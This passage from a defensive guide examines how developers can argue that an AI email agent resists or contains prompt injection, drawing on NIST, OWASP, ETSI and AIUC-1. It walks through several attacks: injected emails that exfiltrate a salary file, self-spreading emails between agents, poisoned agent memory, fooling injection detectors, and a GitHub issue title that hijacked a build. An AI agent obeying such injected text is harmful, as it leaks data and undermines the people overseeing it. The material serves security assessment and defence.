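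A resistance claim has to define its attacker, and NIST's categories of capability and knowledge help with the wording. The sample claim for the email agent concerned an outsider who can email the user and knows the defences. In NIST's terms, this attacker controls a resource and has at least grey-box knowledge. If the testers knew nothing about the filter, their results apply only to a black-box attacker, and the developer should reword the claim. The outsider may also have query access, which the claim doesn't mention, because anyone who can buy the same product can practise on their own copy.

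### Indirect prompt injection as a class

The attacker is a third party in indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and the main user in direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018). These attackers start with different permissions. An employee who gets the agent to search a folder may already have been able to open that folder, but a third party could not have.

The index lists indirect injection under three goals, which correspond to different harms for the email agent:

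- Availability: an email could set the agent a long and pointless task before it gets to the user's request, or convince it that it isn't allowed to search files.
- Integrity: the agent could give a false summary, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent website. It could also carry out the attacker's task in place of the user's, or alongside it.
- Privacy: the agent could forward private mail, or coax the user into revealing something and pass that on.

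The salary file leak fits more than one class. The agent performs the attacker's task, which is an integrity violation. It also leaks data from a resource it can access, and this kind of leak has its own identifier, NISTAML.039. Because the classes overlap, a developer can't count identifiers to learn how many separate attacks a test covered.

### What Vassilev and colleagues conclude about defences

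Besides training the model and marking outside text, developers can filter out instructions or run an injection detector, often a second language model. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against every technique. Designers "may" therefore assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. Because the wording is "may", a developer who doesn't make this assumption hasn't broken a rule.

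The NIST taxonomy gives two examples of such designs. The first uses several models with different permissions. In the email agent, one model could read strangers' emails without having any tools, while another calls the tools without seeing the emails. The second lets a model interact with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. The developer might allow the reading model to return only a date and one of five categories, which cannot contain an instruction. A free-text summary, however, could include the attacker's instruction. Both designs put limits outside the model, as David C recommends, and a developer could use either to support a containment claim.

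Detectors are harder to rely on in an assurance case. Attackers can fool them too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector's failures may be correlated with those of the model it monitors. Suppose that the email agent's filter misses 5% of injections, and that the model, tested without the filter, follows 10%. If the failures were independent, 0.5% of injections would succeed. But if the injections the filter misses tend to be the ones the model follows, the figure could be as high as 5%. A developer who multiplies the two rates has to justify assuming independence, so it is simpler to test the filter and the model together.

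Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack can show that it doesn't.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. This is a strong reason to doubt any claim that a model will never follow a stranger's instructions. It is a weaker objection to a claim that attackers succeed in at most 1% of attempts, because an attacker still has to find such a prompt and get it into an email.

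Attackers will keep inventing techniques, so a defence also has to work against attacks that nobody foresaw when it was designed. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. This is slow and difficult, so evaluations are often weak, and many defences that look powerful soon fail against new kinds of attack. Even a careful evaluation may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

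The NIST taxonomy also calls for researchers to measure a defence's drawbacks alongside its strength. A filter that blocks every email detects every attack, but the bank could not use it. If the developer reports that the filter flags 95% of the reference set, a reviewer should also ask for the share of genuine emails it flags and its detection rate on attacks that testers wrote after the filter was finished.

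### Using the taxonomy in an assurance case

The taxonomy can support one particular step in an assurance case, the claim that the developer has considered every known class of attack. The argument has two premises:

- The NIST index contains every known class of attack on generative systems.
- For each class in the index, the developer has recorded whether it applies to the email agent and, if it does, how the design deals with it.

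The generative part of the index contains 13 classes, several of them under more than one goal. The developer's record for four of them might look like this:

| Class | Attacker | Possible harm | Developer's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | An outsider who sends an email or edits a shared document | Files leave the company; the summary is false; the agent stops working | A filter scans incoming mail. Ordinary code blocks the agent from sending files once it has read a stranger's message. |
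| Direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) | An employee of the bank | The agent opens a folder that is off limits | The file server applies the employee's own permissions to every search. |
| Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Someone who tampers with the model before the developer gets it | The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then misbehaves | The developer checks where the model came from. The block on sending files applies here too. |
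| Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Someone who queries the model to learn whether a record was in its training data | The bank's records are exposed | Not applicable, because nobody trained the model on the bank's data. |

Filling in the table reveals gaps. A developer who worries mainly about stolen files would see that blocking file theft does not address false summaries or a disabled agent. The entry for membership inference holds only as long as nobody trains the model on the bank's mail. The block on sending files works whatever the reason for the model's behaviour, but it appears in two rows, so a bug in its code would undermine both entries.

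The details under a class of attack can expose a worse problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that causes the agent reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. In the design above, the code stops the agent from sending files once it has read a stranger's message, but these copies have no files attached, so they go out. Suppose one of the user's colleagues then asks her own agent to deal with only the copy she received. Because it came from a trusted address, the code treats her agent as having read nothing from a stranger and lets it send files anywhere.

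The developer's containment claim held for one mailbox but fails for two. The developer could repair it by requiring the user's approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read a stranger's email. Alternatively, the code could label everything the agent writes after that point as the stranger's text and keep that label on the text wherever it goes.

In an assurance case, each class of attack in the taxonomy is a possible defeater, and the table records what the developer did about it. A developer who works through the index can hardly overlook prompt injection, which the ETSI provision on threat modelling doesn't mention.

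### What the argument leaves open

The premise that the index contains every known class is doubtful. Vassilev and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a starting point and say it is not exhaustive. It covers the most widely studied and currently effective attacks in a field where they counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. They also leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies. For example, someone who steals the mail server's password can read the user's mail without any injection, and the developer's table would have no row for that attack.

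The report covers agents even more briefly, in a two-paragraph section of fewer than 200 words. Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents are vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative systems, and that tools add risks such as running an attacker's code or leaking data. They add that security research on agents is at an early stage. The section doesn't list attacks specific to agents, and for defences it only refers to other work, though the report elsewhere mentions AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection in agents.

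The classes are also broad. NISTAML.015 covers instructions in the body of an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation and a document that an outsider has edited. A developer could enter "considered" after thinking about only one of these. The taxonomy can't list every route by which outside text reaches the model, because the routes depend on the product. The developer has to trace them in the design and give each its own line.

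Even a complete table would not show how much protection is enough. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends on the use. They also deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system, given what is known about attacks and the limits of defences. A developer could write "risk accepted" beside indirect prompt injection and still truthfully claim to have considered every class in the index.

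So the argument from coverage supports a management claim. To support a stronger claim, the developer needs separate evidence for each row, such as an inspection of the code that blocks files or adaptive tests of the whole agent. The table shows where that evidence is missing, so it helps a reviewer even when many entries are weak.

### What "conforms to the NIST taxonomy" could mean

A taxonomy sets no requirements, so a sales brochure's claim of conformity with this one could mean that the developer uses NIST's terms correctly, or that it has considered every class of attack in the index. A customer might reasonably take the claim to mean that the product resists all of these attacks, which would be far stronger. Vassilev and colleagues describe the document as voluntary guidance that establishes no legal standard, requirement or defence.

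Vassilev (2025), the report's lead author, calls it a "foundational standard" in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides for a forum in spring 2025. The slides also list, among the benefits of the new index, that it "facilitates building compliance-checking products". This seems to contradict the view that nobody can comply with a taxonomy.

The slide makes sense if the identifiers serve as labels. A testing product could report that three of its 200 attempts under NISTAML.015 succeeded, and the bank could compare this with another supplier's result under the same label. The bank could also write a limit into its contract, or a standards body could cite the identifiers in its requirements. In each case somebody else sets the requirement, and the index only identifies the attack. If the product displays a green tick beside NISTAML.015, the bank should ask who chose the pass mark and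 which attacks the product tried. NIST is developing security controls for AI separately, as control overlays.

The index also has faults that would matter to anyone building such a product. The section on indirect injection gives availability attacks the identifier NISTAML.016 and time-consuming background tasks NISTAML.017, but neither identifier appears in the index, so a checker built from the index alone would omit both. The index lists NISTAML.027 as "Misaligned Outputs", but the text uses it for the whole subsection on integrity attacks by indirect injection.

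### Which edition to cite

ETSI refers readers of EN 304 223 to the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for more than eight months when ETSI adopted the standard. The 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, has no index or identifiers and mentions agents only as an item in a list. Vassilev and colleagues end its passage on defences against indirect injection by warning that no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" exists and calling for more research. The advice to design on the assumption that injection will be possible first appears in the 2025 edition, so a developer who follows ETSI's reference will miss the part most useful for a containment claim.

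The classes have also changed. The fourth goal in the 2023 edition was "abuse", which the team renamed "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits, Vassilev explains in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. Emails that spread from agent to agent have moved from abuse to integrity. A developer who built a table from the 2023 edition therefore can't update it just by adding identifiers. The 2025 edition also has fuller sections on supply-chain attacks and on evaluating defences.

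When NIST released the 2025 edition, it planned to update the report every year, but its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists no later edition. According to the page, NIST posted a corrected file in April 2025. In June, it added a note about an error on the page where the index begins, which it intends to fix in a future revision.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments until March 2026 on which security threats are unique to agents, how these threats may change, and how to measure an agent's security. The answers are meant to inform future voluntary guidelines. Until those appear, a developer who claims to have considered every known class of attack on an agent needs other sources too. One candidate is the OWASP project on generative AI security. Vassilev reports that NIST is collaborating with the project on agents.

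## The OWASP risk lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes two ranked lists that are relevant to the email agent. Prompt injection has ranked first in the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications since 2023. The hijacking of an agent's goals ranks first in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Both lists include recommended countermeasures, so a developer can use them to choose safeguards and to look for gaps.

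### How OWASP ranks the risks

Project members write the lists. In a September 2026 announcement, OWASP (2026) says that the project has more than 30,000 members and that hundreds of security experts contributed to the latest LLM list. The project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products.

OWASP (2024) describes using brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners to produce the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024. The project changed its method for the 2026 edition, released on 3 August 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells attack testing for AI agents, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incident record counted for a quarter of the ranking, and the members' vote counted for the rest.

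Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, and would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections went unnoticed, if the databases recorded a stolen file as a data leak without its cause, or if attackers rarely tried. The ranking shows how much practitioners worry about injection, but a developer can't derive an attack success rate from it.

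The new edition also changed the numbering, so excessive agency, which was LLM06 in 2025, is now LLM03. LLM06 is now unbounded consumption, which includes attacks that run up a system's computing costs. A supplier who claims to address LLM06 therefore has to give the year. Claims from before August 2026 refer to the 2025 edition or an earlier one, so a reviewer still needs to know the older entries. Each older entry describes a vulnerability, recommends ways to prevent or limit it, and gives example attacks and further reading.

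### LLM01: prompt injection

OWASP's definition of prompt injection is wider than the one in most assurance cases because it includes accidents. In one of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve his CV and triggers the detection. Because such cases involve no attack, a developer who tests for LLM01 should leave them out of the figures for a resistance claim.

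OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". The 2026 edition is firmer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security firm Citadelo, interprets the new edition as stating plainly that prevention is impossible. Advising developers to assume that attackers will eventually succeed is weaker than saying prevention is impossible, but on either reading, a developer who promises that no injection will ever succeed contradicts OWASP's advice.

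The 2025 entry has seven recommendations. For any of the first six, an inspector can support the safeguard claim by checking that the measure is in place and works as specified. The last column of the table gives the other claim that each recommendation bears on.

| OWASP's recommendation | What it could mean for the email agent | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the model's behaviour | The standing instructions limit the agent to handling mail and tell it to ignore attempts to change them | Resistance |
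| Define output formats and check them in code | Code rejects any tool call without a valid recipient, subject and body | Containment, if the permitted format leaves no room for the harm |
| Filter input and output | One filter scans emails for instructions; another scans replies for confidential text | Resistance |
| Restrict privileges | Ordinary code holds the mail password, and the agent has the minimum access it needs | Containment |
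| Require human approval for high-risk actions | The user approves every outgoing message | Containment, if users catch the bad ones |
| Separate and mark outside content | Code labels each email as untrusted before the model reads it | Resistance |
| Run adversarial tests | Testers attack the agent and its access controls | Evidence for resistance or containment |

The three measures that concern only resistance are meant to keep hostile text from the model, make the model less likely to obey it, or catch the result. Measuring how well they work requires attacking the whole agent. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker splits an instruction across different parts of a CV, and the model puts the parts together. A filter that checks one passage at a time may find nothing wrong with any one part.

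Checking the output format works better for some agents than for others. If the model may return only a date and a category, the check can rule out all but very short leaks. But the email agent writes replies in free text, so a message with a valid recipient and the salary figures in the body would pass.

OWASP advises testers to treat the model as an untrusted user and check whether the access controls hold. Testers can do this by dictating the model's tool calls directly, without first finding a prompt injection that works. If they only send hostile emails and none succeeds, the test never reaches the access controls, and a fault there would stay hidden until an attacker wrote an email that worked.

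### LLM06: excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets an agent take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from its model, whatever made the model malfunction. The vulnerability usually comes from giving the agent too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Because the definition concerns what can happen after the model malfunctions, most of the advice is about containing the damage.

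OWASP is also more confident about the LLM06 measures, which it says "can prevent" excessive agency, than about the LLM01 measures, which it says can only mitigate the impact of injections. That makes sense, because developers control which tools an agent has but not what strangers write. The next table applies the eight preventive measures to the email that asks for the salary file.

| OWASP's recommendation | What it could mean for the email agent | Effect on the salary-file attack |
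|---|---|---|
| Minimise the tools | Remove a web-browsing tool that the agent doesn't need | Closes one way out, but the send tool remains |
| Minimise each tool's functions | The mail tool can't delete messages | None |
| Avoid open-ended tools | The file search can't run other commands | Closes any way out that needs such a command |
| Minimise the tools' permissions | The search covers selected folders only | Blocks the attack if the salary file is elsewhere |
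| Act with the user's own access rights | The search can open only what this employee can open | Blocks the attack unless the employee has access to the file |
| Require user approval | Nothing goes out until the user clicks | Blocks the attack if the user notices |
| Check every request in the receiving system | The mail server compares each message with the bank's rules | Blocks the attack if a rule forbids the message |
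| Sanitise inputs and outputs | Code strips hidden text from emails | Stops the white-on-white version, but not the same words in black |

When an agent acts with its user's own permissions, the protection this gives depends on which user the attacker emails. It prevents a junior employee's agent from opening the payroll folder, but it does not stop an agent working for the head of payroll, who is allowed to open it.

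OWASP also lists logging with monitoring and a cap on how many actions the agent can take in a given time, which limit damage without preventing it. A cap of 20 messages an hour would slow down the self-copying email that Vassilev and colleagues describe, but it would not stop the agent from sending the salary file, which takes only one message.

OWASP's example attack is similar to this one. An assistant summarises a user's mail through a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious email makes it search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests three remedies: a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, and requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. The first two solve the problem for a summariser, but the email agent has to send replies, so it can use only the third.

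The developer could instead put a rule in ordinary code, which is effectively what OWASP advises when it recommends checking every request. OWASP doesn't specify what the rule should be. If the bank's policy allows employees to send files to customers, a check against that policy may let the salary file through, because nothing in the message shows that a stranger asked for it. The rule from David C's post addresses this problem by making the agent's permissions depend on whose text the agent has read.

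### ASI01: agent goal hijack

The agentic list has its own identifiers, ASI01 to ASI10. In ASI01, an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. Galileo's *OWASP ASI01*, a vendor's guide to the entry, lists five possible routes: crafted prompts, poisoned documents, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and corrupted outside data. According to Respan, the LLM list applies to a model that is one component of an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and can affect other systems. Many incidents fall near the boundary between the two, so OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

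Part of the advice on ASI01 extends LLM01 to more kinds of input. The first control given by LatticeFlow, a company that turns the agentic list into tests, is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, including emails, calendar entries and messages from other agents. Checks on that input bear on resistance, as under LLM01. Fidelis Security's summary recommends requiring a human check before an agent's plan or goal changes mid-task. Aikido, also a security vendor, describes a principle behind the whole list that OWASP calls "least agency": an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The human check and least agency both bear on containment, provided something other than the model enforces them.

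The check on changed goals is new compared with the 2025 LLM list, and it is easier to apply when the task is narrowly defined. If the user asks for a summary of one report and the agent tries to send an email, ordinary code can stop the agent because sending email wasn't part of the task. But if the user asks the agent to "deal with this morning's mail", almost any reply could be part of the task. To decide whether sending a file to a stranger is a change of goal, the developer would probably need a second language model as a judge. That judge is a detector that an attacker may be able to fool, so it would bear on resistance and need adaptive testing.

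The earlier containment rule can fail when an agent has memory. Suppose the email agent keeps notes between sessions. On Monday, a stranger's email leads it to write down that the auditors have a new address and want the monthly salary file sent there. The code blocks the agent from sending any files that day because the agent has read a stranger's message. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to send the auditors their file. The agent hasn't read any outside mail in this session, so the code allows it to send the file to the address in its notes, which belongs to the attacker.

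Respan notes that an injection written into long-term memory affects every later session that reads it. For the developer, such an injection is a defeater for the containment claim, even though the rule worked as designed. The code could block the agent from saving notes once it has read a stranger's email, but then the agent couldn't remember a customer's change of address. Alternatively, the code could label the note as the stranger's text, the same repair as for the self-copying email, and reapply the restriction whenever the agent reads the note.

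### What "we address LLM01" may mean

Five developers could each say that their email agent addresses LLM01, and mean the following:

- "Our security policy requires project teams to consider prompt injection." With records showing that the teams did so, this supports a management claim.
- "Our standing instructions tell the model to ignore commands in emails." An inspector can confirm that the sentence is there, which is a very small safeguard claim.
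- "A filter scans every email and flags 95% of our reference set." This is a safeguard claim with a measurement behind it.
- "Testers who knew our defences succeeded in two of 1,000 attempts." This can support a resistance claim of at most 1%, for the kinds of attack they tried.
- "Once the agent has opened a file, our code refuses to send anything to an outside address." This can support a containment claim about stolen files, after someone has checked the other ways out.

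The policy might take its developer an afternoon, while the restriction on sending could take weeks to build and would annoy some users. If a questionnaire had a box for LLM01, all five developers would tick it.

Trend Micro states in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* that its platform "addresses nine" of the ten risks in the 2025 edition. Against LLM01, prompt injection, it lists input and output filtering, validation and access control. A buyer who checks that these are running has a safeguard claim. The access control might also limit the damage from an injection if it restricts what an agent can do, but not if it only decides which employees may use a chatbot. "Addresses" could describe either kind of access control, so the buyer has to ask which one the platform provides.

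### From ten addressed risks to a secure agent

Addressing all ten risks doesn't show that an agent is secure against injection, even if every entry in the developer's table is true. The developer could answer LLM01 with the 95% filter, and LLM06 by removing every tool and permission that the job doesn't require. The search and send tools would remain, so an email that gets past the filter could still make the agent leak the salary file. The other eight answers don't prevent this, because they mostly concern different problems, such as misinformation or the supply chain.

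A developer's answers to the ten OWASP risks may also rest on far fewer than ten measures. RAND, a research organisation, matches security controls to published risks, and it lists strict input validation against three entries in the 2023 numbering: prompt injection, insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure. If a developer relied on input validation alone for all three, a single fault in it would undermine all three answers, just as a bug in the block on sending files would undermine two rows of the NIST table.

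OWASP doesn't offer the list as a test of security. It describes the content of the 2025 edition as "for general informational purposes only". That phrase appears next to a legal disclaimer, so it is limited evidence of OWASP's intent, but in their letter the project leads also credit the 2023 list with raising awareness. Respan reports that OWASP describes its documents as awareness and guidance rather than requirements, but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, says developers should assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it, so a developer who cites the list as proof that its agent can't be fooled is contradicting his advice.

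The entries on prompt injection and excessive agency also have no pass mark, so companies that sell tests set their own criteria. LatticeFlow attaches pass-or-fail evaluations to the ASI01 controls, and Respan issues letter grades with OWASP identifiers beside the findings. Such tests can produce good evidence about a product, but a buyer should ask the same questions about "passed ASI01" as about a green tick beside a NIST identifier. OWASP puts verifiable requirements in a separate document, the AI Security Verification Standard.

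### What a reviewer gains from a shared list

The best reply to these objections is that a shared list makes omissions visible. If every supplier describes its security in its own terms, a bank may not notice that one of them never mentions injected emails. A missing answer is easier to spot when they all use the same ten headings. For example, a buyer who reads Trend Micro's claim that its platform addresses nine of the ten risks will ask about the tenth, but wouldn't have known to ask if the company had advertised "comprehensive protection".

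The reply is sound and justifies putting the list in a contract or questionnaire. But the entries are as broad as NIST's classes, so a supplier can fill the LLM01 row with "filter on incoming mail" without having thought about the agent's own notes. Respan suggests some helpful habits, such as naming the edition, linking each entry to the product feature that exposes it, and reporting untested risks as untested. The bank could also add columns for the type of claim and the evidence. A supplier with only a policy would then have to write "management" beside LLM01, where a competitor might write "containment".

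The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project that ETSI cites, catalogues threats to AI systems and controls against them. It describes each control in more detail than the Top 10 does. A developer who finds an empty row can look there for a control to fill it, and will then need to test that control in the email agent.

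## Schemes that say how conformity is checked

A test result is evidence of conformity only if someone has specified what the tester does and which results pass. Several organisations are working on this. A bank that wants to buy the email agent can ask five questions about each scheme: what it requires about prompt injection, who checks, by what method, against what pass mark, and how long the result remains valid.

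### How ETSI turns a provision into a test

ETSI's guide to the AI baseline leaves conformity checks to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Until ETSI publishes it, two auditors can use different methods to assess the email agent against EN 304 223 without breaking a rule.

ETSI has already written such a pair of documents for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks. EN 303 645 sets the requirements, and TS 103 701 tells a test laboratory how to check them. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes EN 303 645 as focused on outcomes, meaning manufacturers choose their own security measures. The standard aims to stop elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords.

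The password rule in EN 303 645 shows how a requirement becomes a test. Once a device is out of its factory state, any password on it must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. The manufacturer describes, on a standard form, every way of logging in and how it generates the passwords. The laboratory checks on paper whether that method would produce unique passwords, then tests whether the device matches the description. A camera that still accepts "admin" as a password after set-up fails. Any competent laboratory should reach the same verdict, and a pass remains valid unless the manufacturer changes the device.

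Several provisions of the AI baseline could be turned into checks just as easily. For the provision on permissions, the developer could list the email agent's tools and the job each one does. The laboratory would compare the list with the running configuration and try to call a tool that isn't on it. For the provision on logs, the laboratory could send the agent ten emails and look for all ten in the logs.

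The requirement to "withstand" attacks is harder to check, and the device standard has a similar difficulty. It requires many devices to make brute-force attacks over the network (trying one password after another) impracticable. The laboratory has to judge whether the manufacturer's mechanism achieves that, and arithmetic helps. If a camera allows five guesses a minute, an attacker gets 7,200 guesses a day and needs 139 days to try a million passwords. A laboratory can't do the same calculation for injected emails, because the number of possible wordings has no useful limit and nobody knows what share of them work.

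TS 104 216 could require the laboratory to confirm that the developer has documented and tested its safeguards. Laboratories would then reach consistent verdicts, but a developer who added one sentence to the agent's instructions and sent ten test injections might pass alongside one who blocked the agent from sending files. The specification could instead require the laboratory to attack the agent, but the result would then depend on the laboratory's skill at attacking.

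Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, quoted by Future of Privacy Forum, values the device specification, TS 103 701, for the comparability of its test results. A specification for agents would lose some of that comparability if each laboratory adapted its attacks to the agent. Two laboratories that send the same 200 emails will get comparable attack success rates, but a developer can train its model on those emails. Rates from adapted attacks are more relevant to a real attacker, but a bank relying on them can't tell whether a low rate reflects a strong agent or a weak laboratory. A specification could reasonably require both rates, reported separately.

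ETSI's forthcoming report on generative AI, TR 104 159, may not fill the gap. ETSI promises that it will contain more prescriptive specifications where necessary, but describes its focus as deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Prompt injection isn't a named topic, though the report could cover it under confidentiality, since stealing a salary file is a breach of confidentiality.

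### Continuous auditing

In January, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment. ETSI argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that developers update and retrain. The specification covers quality, safety, security, transparency and governance without concentrating on any one kind of misuse, so the requirement about prompt injection has to come from somewhere else, such as the baseline or the bank's contract.

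Continuous auditing would help keep the safeguard claim up to date in the earlier case, where a routine update stopped the filter from scanning attachments. Every hour, an automated check could send the agent a harmless test injection in an attachment and raise an alarm if the filter missed it. The fault would then last about an hour, whereas an annual audit might leave it in place for months.

Frequent automated testing gives less support to a claim that an agent resists prompt injection, because the tests replay known attacks. People would have to keep writing new attacks and adding them to the test set. Even hourly checks are not independent evidence if the developer runs them and reports the results on its own product.

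### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* supplies the testable requirements that OWASP's ranked lists lack. Version 1.0 is the current stable edition, and 1.01 is in development. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on input validation, access control, agentic security and adversarial robustness.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for heads of corporate security, the security consultant Beard recommends AISVS as practical, testable and vendor-neutral. Requirements like this one for agents are plainly testable: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An inspector can look up the schedule, see when the credentials last changed and record a pass or a fail.

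Conformity is less clear for prompt injection. According to the blog post *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), requirement 2.1.1 in a draft from April 2026 covered screening for prompt injection, and 2.1.2 covered an instruction hierarchy. The requirement numbers may differ in version 1.0, where input validation is still the second chapter. An inspector can confirm that a screening filter runs on every email. But if the requirement is only to screen, a filter that catches 60% of injections meets it as fully as one that catches 99%.

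An instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from outside sources. An inspector can see whether the software labels each passage with its rank, but only an attack shows whether the model follows the ranking. A pass on this requirement could therefore mean either that the labels exist or that the model follows them.

*The first real standard for AI security* also recounts an attack that shows why a developer shouldn't stop at the chapter on input. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an outsider could compromise the releases of Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of users. The outsider only had to open an issue (a public bug report) on GitHub with an instruction in its title. The language model that read the title would install a malicious package, which would poison a cache in the build system and use it to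 steal the credentials for publishing Cline's extension.

Preventing a model that reads the titles from installing software, or separating its cache from the one used for releases, would have been more dependable than screening the titles. These measures belong in the AISVS chapters on access control, infrastructure and agentic security. A developer citing the AISVS for a containment claim should therefore also list the requirements in those chapters that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

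OWASP's AISVS assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI applications, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings that need a defence against sophisticated attacks, such as those in regulated industries. An email agent that can open a bank's salary files needs at least Level 2 and arguably Level 3. OWASP also asks people to include the version in each requirement's identifier, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers may change. A claim to meet the AISVS is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the version and the level.

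The statement also doesn't show who did the checking. OWASP intends the standard for developers, architects, security engineers and auditors, and suggests uses ranging from a design checklist to an outside audit, so the developer's own engineer and an independent tester could fill in the same form.

The wiki that accompanies the standard may be as useful as the requirements to someone writing an assurance case. It gives audit steps and the evidence to collect for each one, along with the maturity of the available tools and any open research questions. The notes on tool maturity and open questions are ready-made defeaters. If the wiki rates injection-detection tools as immature, a developer who relies on one should answer that objection before a reviewer raises it.

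In September 2026 OWASP also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems, so a supplier who cites "the OWASP standard" for agents now has to say which document it means as well.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them for one kind of system. In 2025, NIST began a project to write overlays for AI.

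In October 2026, NIST changed the project's name on its project page to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order of 29 September told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old abbreviation, COSAiS. Despite the new name, the overlays still cover ordinary systems such as an email agent, not only unusually powerful ones.

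NIST proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. So far it has issued an outline for only one of the five. That outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), deals with predictive AI, such as fraud detectors, so it is of little use against prompt injection. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft for agents. A supplier's claim at that date to conform to NIST's agent overlay would have been false, because the overlay didn't exist.

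The catalogue already has controls for least privilege and penetration testing. The testing control has blanks for each organisation to fill in with how often to test and which systems to cover. An overlay could fill these in for agents, for instance by calling for a test before every release and after every change of model, with attacks that arrive through emails and shared documents. Since NIST plans to draw on the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the overlay could also refer to indirect injection by its identifier in that taxonomy.

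SP 800-53A, a companion publication to SP 800-53, already gives a general method for checking the controls, in which the assessor examines records, interviews staff and tests mechanisms. For the email agent, an assessor could examine the list of permissions, ask the administrator who may change it and then try a forbidden action. But if the overlay set no threshold for the attack success rate, the assessor would have to use the organisation's own, if it had one.

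The overlays will also be optional. NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them, so even after publication a developer will have to list the controls it adopted. Otherwise the bank can't tell whether the developer adopted the whole overlay or only the easy parts.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

A developer can already buy AIUC-1 certification for an agent, and the process includes attacks on the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, owns the scheme. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six domains. The latest release AIUC cites is from 15 July 2026.

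B001 is the control closest to a resistance claim. As LatticeFlow restates it, B001 calls for an adversarial testing programme "established and conducted by qualified third parties" to validate resilience against adversarial inputs, including prompt injection. The ETSI baseline only recommends independent testers. LatticeFlow's restatement of B001 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. B002 calls for monitoring that detects adversarial inputs in real time and responds to them.

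Other controls concern containment. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, illustrates them with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The developer shows how it validates, authorises and records tool calls and limits their rate or value. It can also add human approval. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

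For the email agent, the forbidden action would be sending the salary file to a stranger. A tester could issue that tool call directly, which tests containment, or email the agent to try to make it issue the call, which tests resistance. The test report should make clear which method the tester used.

#### Tests, pass marks and dates

To get certified, a developer chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, a compliance firm. The British Standards Institution (BSI) also offers the certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

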